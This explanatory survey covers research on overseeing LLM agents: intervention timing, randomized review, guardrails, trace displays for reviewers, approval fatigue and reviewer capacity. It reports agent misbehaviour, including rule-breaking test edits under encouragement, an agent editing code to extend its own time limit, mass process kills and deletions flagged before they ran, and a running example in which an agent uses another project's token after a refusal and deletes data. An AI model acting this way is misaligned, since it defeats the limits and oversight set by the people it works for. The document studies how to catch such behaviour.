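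An agent that fails a task once may succeed the next time without help. If it succeeds in half of its attempts at every task, comparing two batches of unassisted runs would give r = 0.5 and d = 0.5, as though an intervention had rescued half of the failures and broken half of the successes. The two cancel out in the gain, but anyone who looks only at failed runs will count lucky second attempts as rescues. The estimate for a perfect predictor probably includes some of this luck, since it keeps every success from the first attempt and gives only the failures another chance.

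*ReplayRCA* removes luck by using a placebo. The software restores the simulated back office to its exact state before the chosen step, carries out the overseer's replacement action, and lets the agent continue alone. It does this five times. It then does the same five times with the agent's original action:

effect = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The placebo, which restarted failed runs from a random step without changing anything, made a large difference. The agent then succeeded 27.7% of the time.

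Five language models each oversaw 87 runs by agents that handled refunds, cancellations, emails and stock for an online shop. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure.

| Overseer | Failing runs it intervened in | Effect on failing runs | Successful runs it interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
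| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

All five models intervened in nearly every failing run, so the differences in effect must come mostly from when they intervened and what they did. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document or an order. Such interventions made up 81% of its total in failing runs, compared with 41% to 48% for the other models. The agent could read the document and still make the same mistake later. When Sol was given the complete runs and told that they had failed, its corrections raised success by 45.2 points. None of the three other models tested both ways showed a clear difference between the two.

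One failed run from that after-the-fact test shows how much the choice of action matters. The agent had not sent a customer a complete email about compensation. Several models corrected the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five under the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash had been told that the run failed, but it made the result worse by changing the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed in all five continuations, whereas it had succeeded in three of five when the software replayed the agent's original refund.

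Interrupting successful runs did almost no damage, with average effects between 0 and +0.8 points. Two features of the design may help explain the sharp difference from MiniMax's losses. The overseers could change an action but could not send the agent a warning that might make it less confident. The researchers also kept only successful runs in which the agent succeeded again in at least four of five replays, which excluded the runs that an interruption could most easily turn into failures.

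About 71% of the runs were heading for failure, far more than most overseers would face. *ReplayRCA* subtracts 5 points for each intervention. If only 5% of runs were heading for failure, and interventions had no effect on the rest, Gemini would gain 1.7 points per run after this deduction, but GPT-6 Luna would lose 0.1 because of its false alarms. All the runs came from one simulated company, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures, so the effects may differ in size on other work.

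### Assigning review at random

Replay works only if software can restore the environment exactly, which it can't do once a real customer has read an email. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of review without restoring anything. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, the software randomly selects whether a reviewer checks the call or the agent carries it out directly.

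If the storage agent proposed 400 deletions over many runs, about 200 would go to review. If 75% of the runs ended well after a reviewed deletion and 65% after an unreviewed one, review would have an estimated effect of 10 percentage points. Because deletions were chosen for review at random, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average. The researchers also adjust for differences between the runs before the deletion, which makes the estimate more precise.

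That estimate describes one review in a run where chance also decides all the later reviews. A company would more often want to know the effect of a fixed policy, such as reviewing every deletion and nothing else. Few recorded runs follow such a policy by luck. If an agent makes ten more calls, the chance that none goes to review is about 1 in 1,000. Sawarni and colleagues therefore use a statistical model to estimate and subtract the effects of the reviews the policy would have left out. The resulting estimates are reliable only if the model describes those effects correctly.

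In simulated customer-service tasks, with 2,280 runs per agent, GPT-6 Luna reviewed tool calls by agents built on GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. It could approve a call, replace it, or suggest a question for the customer. Reviewing order cancellations and changes to ordered items made the GPT-5 nano agent more successful, but the result for payment changes was inconclusive. For the Claude Haiku agent, reviewing calls that only read data had an average effect close to zero, although reviewing the subset that looked up account details helped.

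The researchers then ran nine review policies for GPT-5 nano directly, with 456 runs each. All nine did better than no review, both in these runs and in the statistical model's estimates. For eight of them, the direct result fell within the model's 95% confidence interval, which is a useful check on the model's assumptions.

Reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls to a timestamp-building tool on a simulated phone raised the task score by 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 12.6). For all time and calculation tools, the gain was 1.8 points (−0.2 to 3.8). Sawarni and colleagues looked at 49 overlapping groups of calls, so two or three intervals could exclude zero by chance even if review had no effect. They recommend a separate trial before acting on such a result.

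The same design can measure a harmful intervention. In a coding experiment, the software sometimes sent an agent based on Qwen3.5 Flash a message encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. This raised the share of runs with a violation by 5.7 percentage points when the agent was already passing at least 80% of the tests, and by 0.3 points when it was passing fewer than half. An overseer's messages might also have different effects at different stages of a run.

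Random assignment measures only the net effect. A gain of 10 points could mean that review rescued 10 runs in 100 and broke none, or that it rescued 25 and broke 15. Random assignment also requires letting some calls through unreviewed, which is hard to justify for an irreversible deletion. A company could review a randomly chosen 95% of deletions and let the other 5% through, but it would need more runs to get an equally precise answer than with an even split.

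### Redirecting the agent or pausing for a person

The content of an intervention may matter as much as its timing. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, built HiSentinel, a small language model that checks each action a coding agent proposes. It can allow the action, withhold it and explain how to correct it, or pause the run to ask for information, permission or access that only a person can supply.

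HiSentinel's training labels came mainly from GPT-5.5. It read recorded runs, including what happened after each action, and judged whether intervening would have made the agent more likely to complete the task. People checked its proposed interventions and rejected 25.3%. Nobody reran the tasks with the interventions in place, so the labels remain judgments about what would have happened. A larger model that had access to what happened next also guided the training, but in use HiSentinel receives only the run so far and the proposed action.

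The main test used 50 software-repair tasks. An agent based on Qwen3-Coder solved 15 of them on its own. The table compares three overseers built on the same 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Overseer | Interventions | Failures rescued | Successes broken | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSentinel | 242 | 8 of 35 | 1 of 15 | 22 |
| Untrained model checking each action | 24 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 15 | 16 |
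| SWE-PRM, feedback every five steps | 284 | 1 of 35 | 6 of 15 | 10 |

HiSentinel and SWE-PRM intervened about equally often, with opposite results. For HiSentinel, r = 23% and d = 7%, so it would help any agent that failed more than about 23% of the time. For SWE-PRM, r = 3% and d = 40%, so it would help only if the agent failed more than about 93% of the time, and the agent's failure rate was 70%.

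In one of the rescues, the agent was trying to suppress a false warning in a documentation tool and proposed an edit that would have had no effect. HiSentinel withheld the edit and asked for a more focused correction. The agent looked at the code again, moved the check to the right place and passed the tests. Without HiSentinel, it had failed the task.

The net gain of seven tasks is uncertain. When Zhao and colleagues had HiSentinel reuse earlier calculations to save computing time, the agent solved 18 tasks instead of 22, even though the change altered only 13 of HiSentinel's decisions in a check of 896 identical inputs. If such a small change can lower the result by four tasks, ordinary runs could easily differ by as much. However, HiSentinel improved all three agents tested, on both sets of tasks. On the repair tasks, the success rate rose from 20% to 30% for Devstral and from 60% to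 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 100 tasks with important details removed, it rose by 10 points for Qwen3-Coder, 8 for Devstral and 3 for Claude Sonnet. These overall rates do not show how much of the gain came from pausing for a person.

HiSentinel's errors also had different effects from the critic's. A version trained without the larger model's guidance raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the interventions that were needed, and the agent solved only 17 tasks. Zhao and colleagues explain that a coding agent can sometimes recognize a mistaken objection and carry on, but a bad edit goes through if the overseer misses it. In HotPotQA, a false alarm could make an agent abandon an answer it already had. Specific advice may disrupt an agent less than a general warning, but the two studies also used different agents and tasks. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced their general warning with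 advice tailored to the task, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

### When forecasts of consequences help

Some guardrails use a model to forecast the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements: no forecasts, forecasts that the agent could request and was free to ignore, and a mandatory check that blocked an action if the forecast was bad. In the main comparison, the same model acted as agent and forecaster.

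The table shows how the mandatory check changed the results compared with using no forecasts. In the digital office tasks, the safety score measures how well the agent respected limits on tools, data and information flow. In the household tasks, a safe success is a completed task that also passed the safety checks.

| Model | Office: safety score | Office: completion score | Household: safe success | Household: completion |
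|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +8.3 | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | +2.7 | +0.1 | +12.6 | −3.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +10.1 | −8.4 | −7.1 | −4.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | +5.8 | −4.7 | −1.5 | −3.5 |

The check improved safety for all four models in the office tasks, but only for Gemini in the household tasks. It also used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) in the office tasks and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks.

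Optional forecasts had smaller and less consistent effects. In the office, they changed the safety score by between −3.4 and +2.6 points. Agents that consulted a forecast there usually changed their action, but seldom to a safer one. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of safe success was 5.5 points lower when forecasts were available than when they were not, but it never requested one, so the forecasts cannot have caused the drop. The drop could be due to chance or a reaction to the extra tool, and the smaller changes in the table may have similar causes.

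To find out whether the content of the forecasts mattered, the researchers replaced it in the mandatory check for Qwen's office tasks.

| Information given to the check | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts and no check | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecasts | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecasts | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Real result from an isolated copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

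Irrelevant text gave a higher safety score than real forecasts, and reversed forecasts gave the highest. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so a higher safety score alone does not show that the forecasts were useful. Real forecasts did improve safety with little loss in task completion. A fairer test would compare them with a check that blocks the same number of actions at random.

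Trying each action in an isolated copy of the environment gave its real immediate result instead of a forecast, but did not improve safety any further. Zhao and colleagues found that agents still broke rules later in the run. Forecasting that far ahead is also difficult, since several of the models they tested missed many more risks beyond the next action than in the next action itself.

### What remains unknown about human overseers

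Language models oversaw the agents in all of these experiments, including HiSentinel, which decides when to involve a person. Therefore, r and d are unknown for human overseers.

People could have a higher r, because they may know things that are not in the trace. For example, an employee can say which volume holds the accounts and whether anyone authorized the token. People might also have a lower d. When Teo and colleagues compared people and models as teachers, the people interrupted about half as many of the students who would have succeeded alone as the models did. But the students in the spaceship experiment were poor at predicting which of the AI's landings would fail, and poor predictions would reduce r and increase d. Agents may also respond differently to a message from their user than to an automatic warning.

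The overseers in *ReplayRCA* answered between 746 and 964 questions about pending actions over 87 runs. A person asked that many questions might start approving actions without reading them, so a result from the first hour of an experiment might not apply to the tenth.

Random assignment would work for human review as well. If half of an agent's runs succeed without review, detecting a 5-point improvement with 80% power would take about 1,570 runs with a review and as many without, assuming one randomized decision per run. At one minute each, the reviews would take about 26 hours.

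## How an agent's actions are shown to the reviewer

A reviewer who has only a minute for each action relies heavily on what the screen shows. A log shows what the agent has done, but to anticipate and judge an action, the reviewer also needs to know the goal, the pending action, its likely effect, the assumptions the agent has made and what is still undecided.

The agent's assumptions and open questions are especially useful for predicting what it will do next. An agent that assumes any idle storage volume is disposable will probably propose deleting the next idle one it finds. An open question, such as whether the agent may use a credential it has found, marks a point where the run could still take more than one course.

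### A log, a summary and a display for deciding

Suppose the storage agent has used the other project's token at step 6 and now proposes deleting volume 3, the largest. A raw log might look like this:

```
09:14:02  volumes.list                           ok       8 items
09:14:12  file.read          test-system.conf    ok       214 lines
09:14:22  volumes.last_used  volume-3            error    credential refused
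09:14:32  file.search        "token"             ok       1 match
09:14:42  file.read          billing/access.txt  ok       12 lines
09:14:52  volumes.last_used  volume-3            ok       31 March
09:15:02  volumes.delete     volume-3            pending
```

The log is accurate, but a reviewer has to work out what matters. It shows the same query failing and then succeeding 30 seconds later, but not that the agent switched to another project's token in between. The reviewer has to search a 214-line file for the names of the test volumes to find that volume 3 is not one of them. The log also leaves out the goal and what the deletion would destroy.

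A short summary might read: "Volume 3 is the largest volume and has not been used since March. Deleting it will free 500 GB." Both sentences are true and much easier to read than the log, but they omit the refusal and the borrowed token. They also imply that unused data is unneeded, when a company may go months without opening last year's accounts and still need them.

A display designed for the decision could look like this:

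| Item | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Goal | Free up space; the employee did not say which volumes could go |
| Pending action | Delete volume 3, using a token from the billing project |
| Likely effect | Frees 500 GB and destroys the contents; no snapshot exists |
| Assumptions | The company does not need a volume that has been idle since March; the agent may use the token |
| Undecided | Nobody has checked what volume 3 contains |

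This display would already be useful after step 5, when it could show that the agent had found a token and that nobody had decided whether the agent was allowed to use it. The reviewer could then decide before the agent proposed a deletion.

The software could copy the pending action directly from the tool call. The agent's assumptions are harder to fill in, because it may not report an assumption it never recognized as a choice.

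### Errors that people missed in a detailed display

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser. Its standard display shows the plan, each action with an explanation, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

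In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes.

In the aquarium task, the agent most often went wrong by making assumptions. In six attempts, it could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the participants in those attempts noticed, and none of the three worked out the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

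In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items in the cart while the browser showed two, and the participant believed the trace. During the aquarium task, another participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

Participants found the display repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. They also changed their minds about what they wanted as results came in. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided five was probably enough. A display can compare an action with the stated goal, but the user may not have settled on that goal yet.

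### Three ways to condense a trace

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the main actions as connected boxes. A citation display explained the answer in text, with links to supporting screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer, whether the agent had met them, and the assumptions it had made. Participants judged whether the answers from finished tasks were correct, with the full trace still available.

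| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each display had its own three tasks, so some of these differences may come from the tasks. The participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. The storage agent lists the volumes, checks when one was last used, and deletes it because it is idle, a process that would also look reasonable.

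People found the specification disconnected from the sequence of events, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other two displays. One participant preferred it because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other displays gave an impression of confidence that the evidence did not support.

### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

The third study tested a new display that combined the full trace with a specification. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and users could click on it to go to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged the agent's answers, half of which were wrong, on four finished tasks with the standard display and four with the new one.

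The paper reports percentages and averages, which correspond to the counts in this table. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
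| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People caught wrong answers about 41 seconds faster with the new display but did not catch more of them. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that participants had rejected with the standard display.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard display, people were less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, so their doubt gave them some reason to look again. With the new display, they were about equally sure of both.

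These effects are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved included zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence about missed errors barely excluded it. Participants could also search the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have made the results more similar across conditions.

The green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers prepared the annotations by hand and deliberately followed the agent's own account, so a requirement received a tick even when the trace wrongly claimed that the agent had met it. A safer display would show a tick only after something other than the agent has checked the claim. In the storage example, "volume 3 is not needed" would stay marked unknown until someone checked its contents.

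### Finding an answer and noticing a problem

Two other studies found that a better display made people faster and more accurate. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. A user can open a desk to see a feed of actions, a timeline, the commands the agent ran or the files it produced. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a chain of icons. Larger icons mark actions that took longer, and failed actions appear in red.

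Both studies compared the new display with one that came with the agent software, using recorded runs.

| Display | Participants | Correct answers, existing display | Correct answers, new display | Time per question, existing display | Time per question, new display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGUI | 8 | 80% | 93% | 145 s | 90 s |
| VibeTrace | 20 | 76% | 95% | 99.7 s | 44.0 s |

AgentGUI's users also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration. Part of the difference in accuracy comes from one participant, who scored 50% with the existing display.

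These results are compatible with those of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues because the participants had different tasks. Participants in the AgentGUI and VibeTrace studies knew what to look for because they were answering specific questions, such as how the agent had spent its time or what had caused an error. The AgentGUI quiz also included directions to the relevant information. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants had to notice for themselves that something was wrong. An overseer who already suspects the storage agent of using a borrowed token could confirm it faster with VibeTrace, but the study does not show that VibeTrace would make an overseer suspicious in the first place.

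Speed alone may not be enough either. In the earlier example, the agent deleted the volume 20 seconds after opening the token file, so even 44 seconds would be too slow. A reviewer would still need an approval gate to hold the deletion.

VibeTrace marks failed actions with red icons, which helped one user find out why an agent hadn't produced a web page. The agent was supposed to research two designs and present them on the page, and its run had three red icons. The first marked a temporary limit on web searches, which did no lasting damage. The other two appeared because the agent had no tool for writing files. But a harmful action can succeed, and then it isn't marked red. In the storage trace, only the refused query at step 3 would be red, while the use of the borrowed token and the deletion would look normal.

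Yan and colleagues also interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents before building VibeTrace. The users questioned the reliability of summaries written by agents and preferred records of what the agent had done. Most looked at the record after the run, though some watched intermediate steps when a task was ambiguous or risky.

In a later study, eight expert users gave VibeTrace live coding tasks. They typically started with the conversation, used the overview to find a relevant part of the run, and then opened the details, rather than watching the whole trace continuously. A user who finds a mistake can start a new branch from an earlier step, keeping the work done before it instead of restarting completely. Branching could not, however, restore a volume that the agent had deleted in the meantime.

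### Choices the agent did not mention

Reviewers can look something up only if they know to ask about it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether language models can find consequential choices that a coding agent made without drawing the user's attention to them. A program that did this well could fill in the "assumptions" row of the storage display.

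The benchmark has three sets of 100 cases. In one, the researchers removed conditions from a program's written requirements, and the model must identify which of the program's rules the document no longer covers. In another, they changed five behaviours in a program without causing any of its existing tests to fail. For example, a program that should count only exact matches as correct might accept answers with a similar meaning, which would change what its score represents.

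The third set, which most closely resembles an overseer's job, uses real sessions in which a user objected to one of the agent's decisions. The model receives the trace up to the objection and has to identify the decision and the supporting evidence. In one example, an agent's clean-up could delete saved data that the user had asked to keep.

Sun and colleagues gave each model either the original trace or a version that grouped related requests, actions and responses. Ordinary software did the grouping without a language model and kept links to the original record. Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched the decision that the user had objected to. The table gives results for five of the eight models.

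| Model | Decision score, original trace | Decision score, grouped trace | Evidence found, original trace | Evidence found, grouped trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.513 | 0.508 | 54% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.480 | 0.493 | 55% | 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.443 | 0.518 | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.378 | 0.480 | 48% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.258 | 0.280 | 34% | 37% |

Grouping the trace usually helped, but even the best models were far from reliable. Performance also fell on longer traces, which are the hardest for people to read themselves. Three models given the original traces found at least one piece of the right evidence an average of 66.7% of the time for the shortest third of traces and 42.2% for the longest third.

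The task was also easier than real monitoring in one respect, because the instructions told the models that every trace contained an important unconfirmed decision. The models never had to determine whether there was anything to report, so their scores do not measure how often a monitor would alert a reviewer unnecessarily. But a model could lose points for reporting a different decision that was also worth checking, because the scoring used the one the user had complained about.

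Sun and colleagues also connected their method to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and tried it on five research tasks adapted from real problems. In one, data meant for checking a model had leaked into its training data and made results appear to improve. In another, a test of an online service had passed by using a stored response instead of contacting the service. Codex disclosed the problem in all five cases with the added review and in none without it. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they do not show how often the review would work in ordinary use.

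AgentGUI has an automated manager that similarly reviews completed work. It splits the task into criteria and checks each one against the transcript and the agent's files. If something is missing, it sends the agent back to work. In one test, this raised a small model's completion rate from 44% to 78%, but the scoring checked only whether the required files existed. The agent with the manager also got another attempt, which alone could explain some of the gain.

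### Involving the user before the agent acts

Users can also correct an agent's assumptions before it acts on them. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out in a simulated environment. The researchers varied how much users took part in planning and in execution.

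Involving users helped them repair weak plans and execution errors, which could improve the result. But it also took more mental effort and made users less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks they made the plan worse. He et al. conclude that the amount of involvement should depend on the task and the user.

Taking part did not help people judge when to trust the outcome. He and colleagues suspect that plausible plans led users to trust the agent when it was wrong, much as a reasonable process reassured people looking at the flowchart. But taking part lowered confidence in this study, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new display raised it. Either change helps only if people become more confident when they are right and less confident when they are wrong.

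An approved plan also omits any steps the agent improvises later. An employee might approve "list the volumes, find the unused ones, delete them", which does not mention searching for another credential. The agent decided to do that only after the provider refused its query. A display could compare each pending action with the approved plan and mark any that depart from it. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants asked for something similar because they could not easily see what had changed when the agent revised its plan.

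### Showing several possible futures

An approval request usually shows one action, so the reviewer has to imagine what it might lead to. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes that the agent simulate several possible continuations and show them to the user before the agent or the user commits to an action.

In one example, an agent planning a trip recommends a cheap flight with a one-hour connection. A user who sees only this option might approve it. The proposed display also shows the connection's 30% risk of delay, a later flight that costs $50 more and avoids that risk, and a flight to a different airport, which the user might not have considered.

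For the storage agent, one simulated future could end with volume 3 deleted and no way to recover the accounts. In another, the agent asks the employee what the volume contains, and in a third it saves a snapshot elsewhere first. The reviewer would then have an option besides approving or rejecting the deletion.

A designer must choose how far ahead to simulate, how many possible futures to show, and how much detail to include (He and Lim). Simulating further ahead can reveal later consequences, but errors accumulate. Showing more futures gives the reviewer more to compare but takes longer to read. A detailed simulation, such as running the code, is slower than a language model's rough sketch, but the sketch may contain made-up facts or leave out important ones.

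Choosing which futures to show is also difficult. A small random sample could easily miss an unlikely deletion. The display could include the most harmful plausible future, but it should then show that future's estimated probability, or the reviewer might mistake an unlikely danger for a likely one.

He and Lim present this as a proposal and report no test with users. In the guardrail experiments, optional forecasts in the office tasks seldom led agents to safer actions, which is a reason for caution. People might use such forecasts better, particularly if they know something the agent does not. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers the same pending actions with and without simulated futures, then comparing how many harmful actions they reject, how many harmless ones they approve, and how long they take.

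### What a reviewer needs besides a display

A person needs more than a clear display to intervene in time. Passi and Singh argue from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that an overseer must first know enough about the agent's abilities and limits, be able to observe what it is doing, and have real control over it.

The AI Scientist is an agent that the company Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. To stop this, a person overseeing the agent would need to know that an agent might do it, see the edit among the other changes, and be able to block it. A display can help the person see the edit, but it doesn't give them a way to block it.

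The laboratory team that Passi and Singh studied compares agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. The team runs the agents under fixed conditions, without watching them continuously, and then examines the outputs, traces and failures. The fieldwork is therefore better evidence about how experts recognize a failure afterwards than about whether they could have stopped it in time.

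Passi and Singh warn that more reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because people become complacent and failures are less noticeable. They recommend deliberately adding friction at points where a user can inspect or redirect the work. They also argue that the organization using an agent should give overseers enough time, training and authority to act on what they find. In the storage example, a reviewer might see from the display that the token belongs to another project but still be unable to help if only that project's manager can revoke it.

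## Choosing which actions a person reviews

A reviewer with a clear display and the authority to act can still review only a limited number of actions. At 20 seconds per review, one person can handle 180 actions an hour. The storage agent takes ten seconds per step, so it proposes 360 actions an hour, and reviewing them all would take two people working without a break. With more agents, the share that one person can review falls quickly.

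| Agents | Actions per hour | Share one person can review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 50% |
| 10 | 3,600 | 5% |
| 100 | 36,000 | 0.5% |

The practical limit is lower, because a queue forms before the reviewer runs out of time. If requests arrive at random and each takes exactly 20 seconds, the average wait before a review begins is

wait = 20 s × u / (2 × (1 − u))

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that goes on reviews. The wait is 10 seconds when the reviewer is busy half the time, 90 seconds at 90%, and over 16 minutes at 99%.

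### Reviewing everything or nothing

Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file write and shell command, so users could not start a large task and walk away (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

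Users approved 97% of the prompts that appeared. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% deserved refusal. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than single commands. They may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which is seldom a reason to reject a simple command such as one that lists files.

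Reviewing nothing removes the delay but lets every harmful action through. During one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on a server cluster). It also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran, but with no checks Claude would have carried them out.

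### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic also reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

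That decline fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests accumulate. Testers who click quickly also see more prompts, so the decline may partly reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful from the start.

Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action in place of the user, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. The commands were all dangerous, so the figure doesn't measure how often auto mode blocks safe ones. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous actions would still get through, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

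People did much better in a browser game in which they approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (scalex.dev, August 2026) covers more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The miss rate depended on how obvious the danger was.

| Type of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting the whole file system | 11.7% |
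| Lasting changes | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | Contacting an unknown server | 33.4% |
| Going beyond the task | Reading cloud credentials | 35.0% |

Players most often missed "npm run analyze", a command that runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". The history just above the prompt showed that this script sent data to an outside server, but 64.7% of players approved it. Players also blocked harmless commands, such as the routine deletion of a folder of build output, which they refused 45% of the time.

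The players caught about two thirds of the threats, while Anthropic's testers caught about one in seven. The two groups saw different commands and had different expectations. Players knew they were looking for threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. The testers did not know what the study was measuring, and each saw a single dangerous command among routine ones. Ordinary work is much more like the testers' situation.

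### When more review makes a system less safe

If attention runs out, reviewing a harmless action can make a reviewer more likely to miss a dangerous one later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulated reviewer who catches every dangerous action until reaching a capacity of C reviews, and then tires:

reliability at review n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

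With a capacity of 25, reliability falls to 50% at the 50th review and reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th.

Suppose this reviewer faces 100 actions in random order, 20 of them dangerous. Reviewing all 100 would catch about 11 of the dangerous ones. If the software instead sends only the 25 actions it rates riskiest, and 15 of those are dangerous, the reviewer catches all 15. But if the ratings are poor and only 8 of the 25 are dangerous, reviewing all 100 is better. The benefit of reviewing fewer actions therefore depends on how well the software selects them.

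Turan applied the model to 125 coding-agent actions, 83 of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or blocking. Anthropic's Claude Haiku or a set of fixed rules rated each action's risk from 0 to 100, and every action above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
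| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The claim that more review can lower safety comes from this model, which involved no human participants. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Anthropic's experiment supports the idea that attention declines, but it did not test whether showing people fewer routine prompts would help. Researchers could test this by randomly varying how many routine requests people see before the same dangerous one.

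A limit on routine reviews could also make it harder for someone to hide a harmful action by overloading the reviewer.

### Rules for selecting actions

Several rules could determine which actions a person reviews. The table applies them to the storage agent, which finds a token at step 5, uses it at step 6 and proposes a deletion at step 7.

| Rule for review | What the reviewer would see | Main weakness |
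|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions | The deletion at step 7 | Lets the use of the token pass |
| High estimated risk | Probably steps 6 and 7 | Only as good as the risk estimates |
| Uncertainty about the next action | The situation after step 5, when several actions are plausible | Lets predictable harm pass |
| Fixed checkpoints, such as every fourth step | The run after steps 4 and 8 | The deletion falls between two checks |
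| Forecast of when this user would step in | Whatever this employee usually questions | Repeats the employee's blind spots |

The irreversibility rule doesn't require a forecast, because the software can apply it to the pending action. It also sends few actions to review. If 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its sample, ten storage agents would produce about 29 irreversible calls an hour. Reviewing the irreversible calls from about 62 agents would take up all of one reviewer's time.

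An estimate of risk can cover reversible actions too. A review is worth roughly

value of a review = chance of harm × size of the harm × chance that the reviewer catches it

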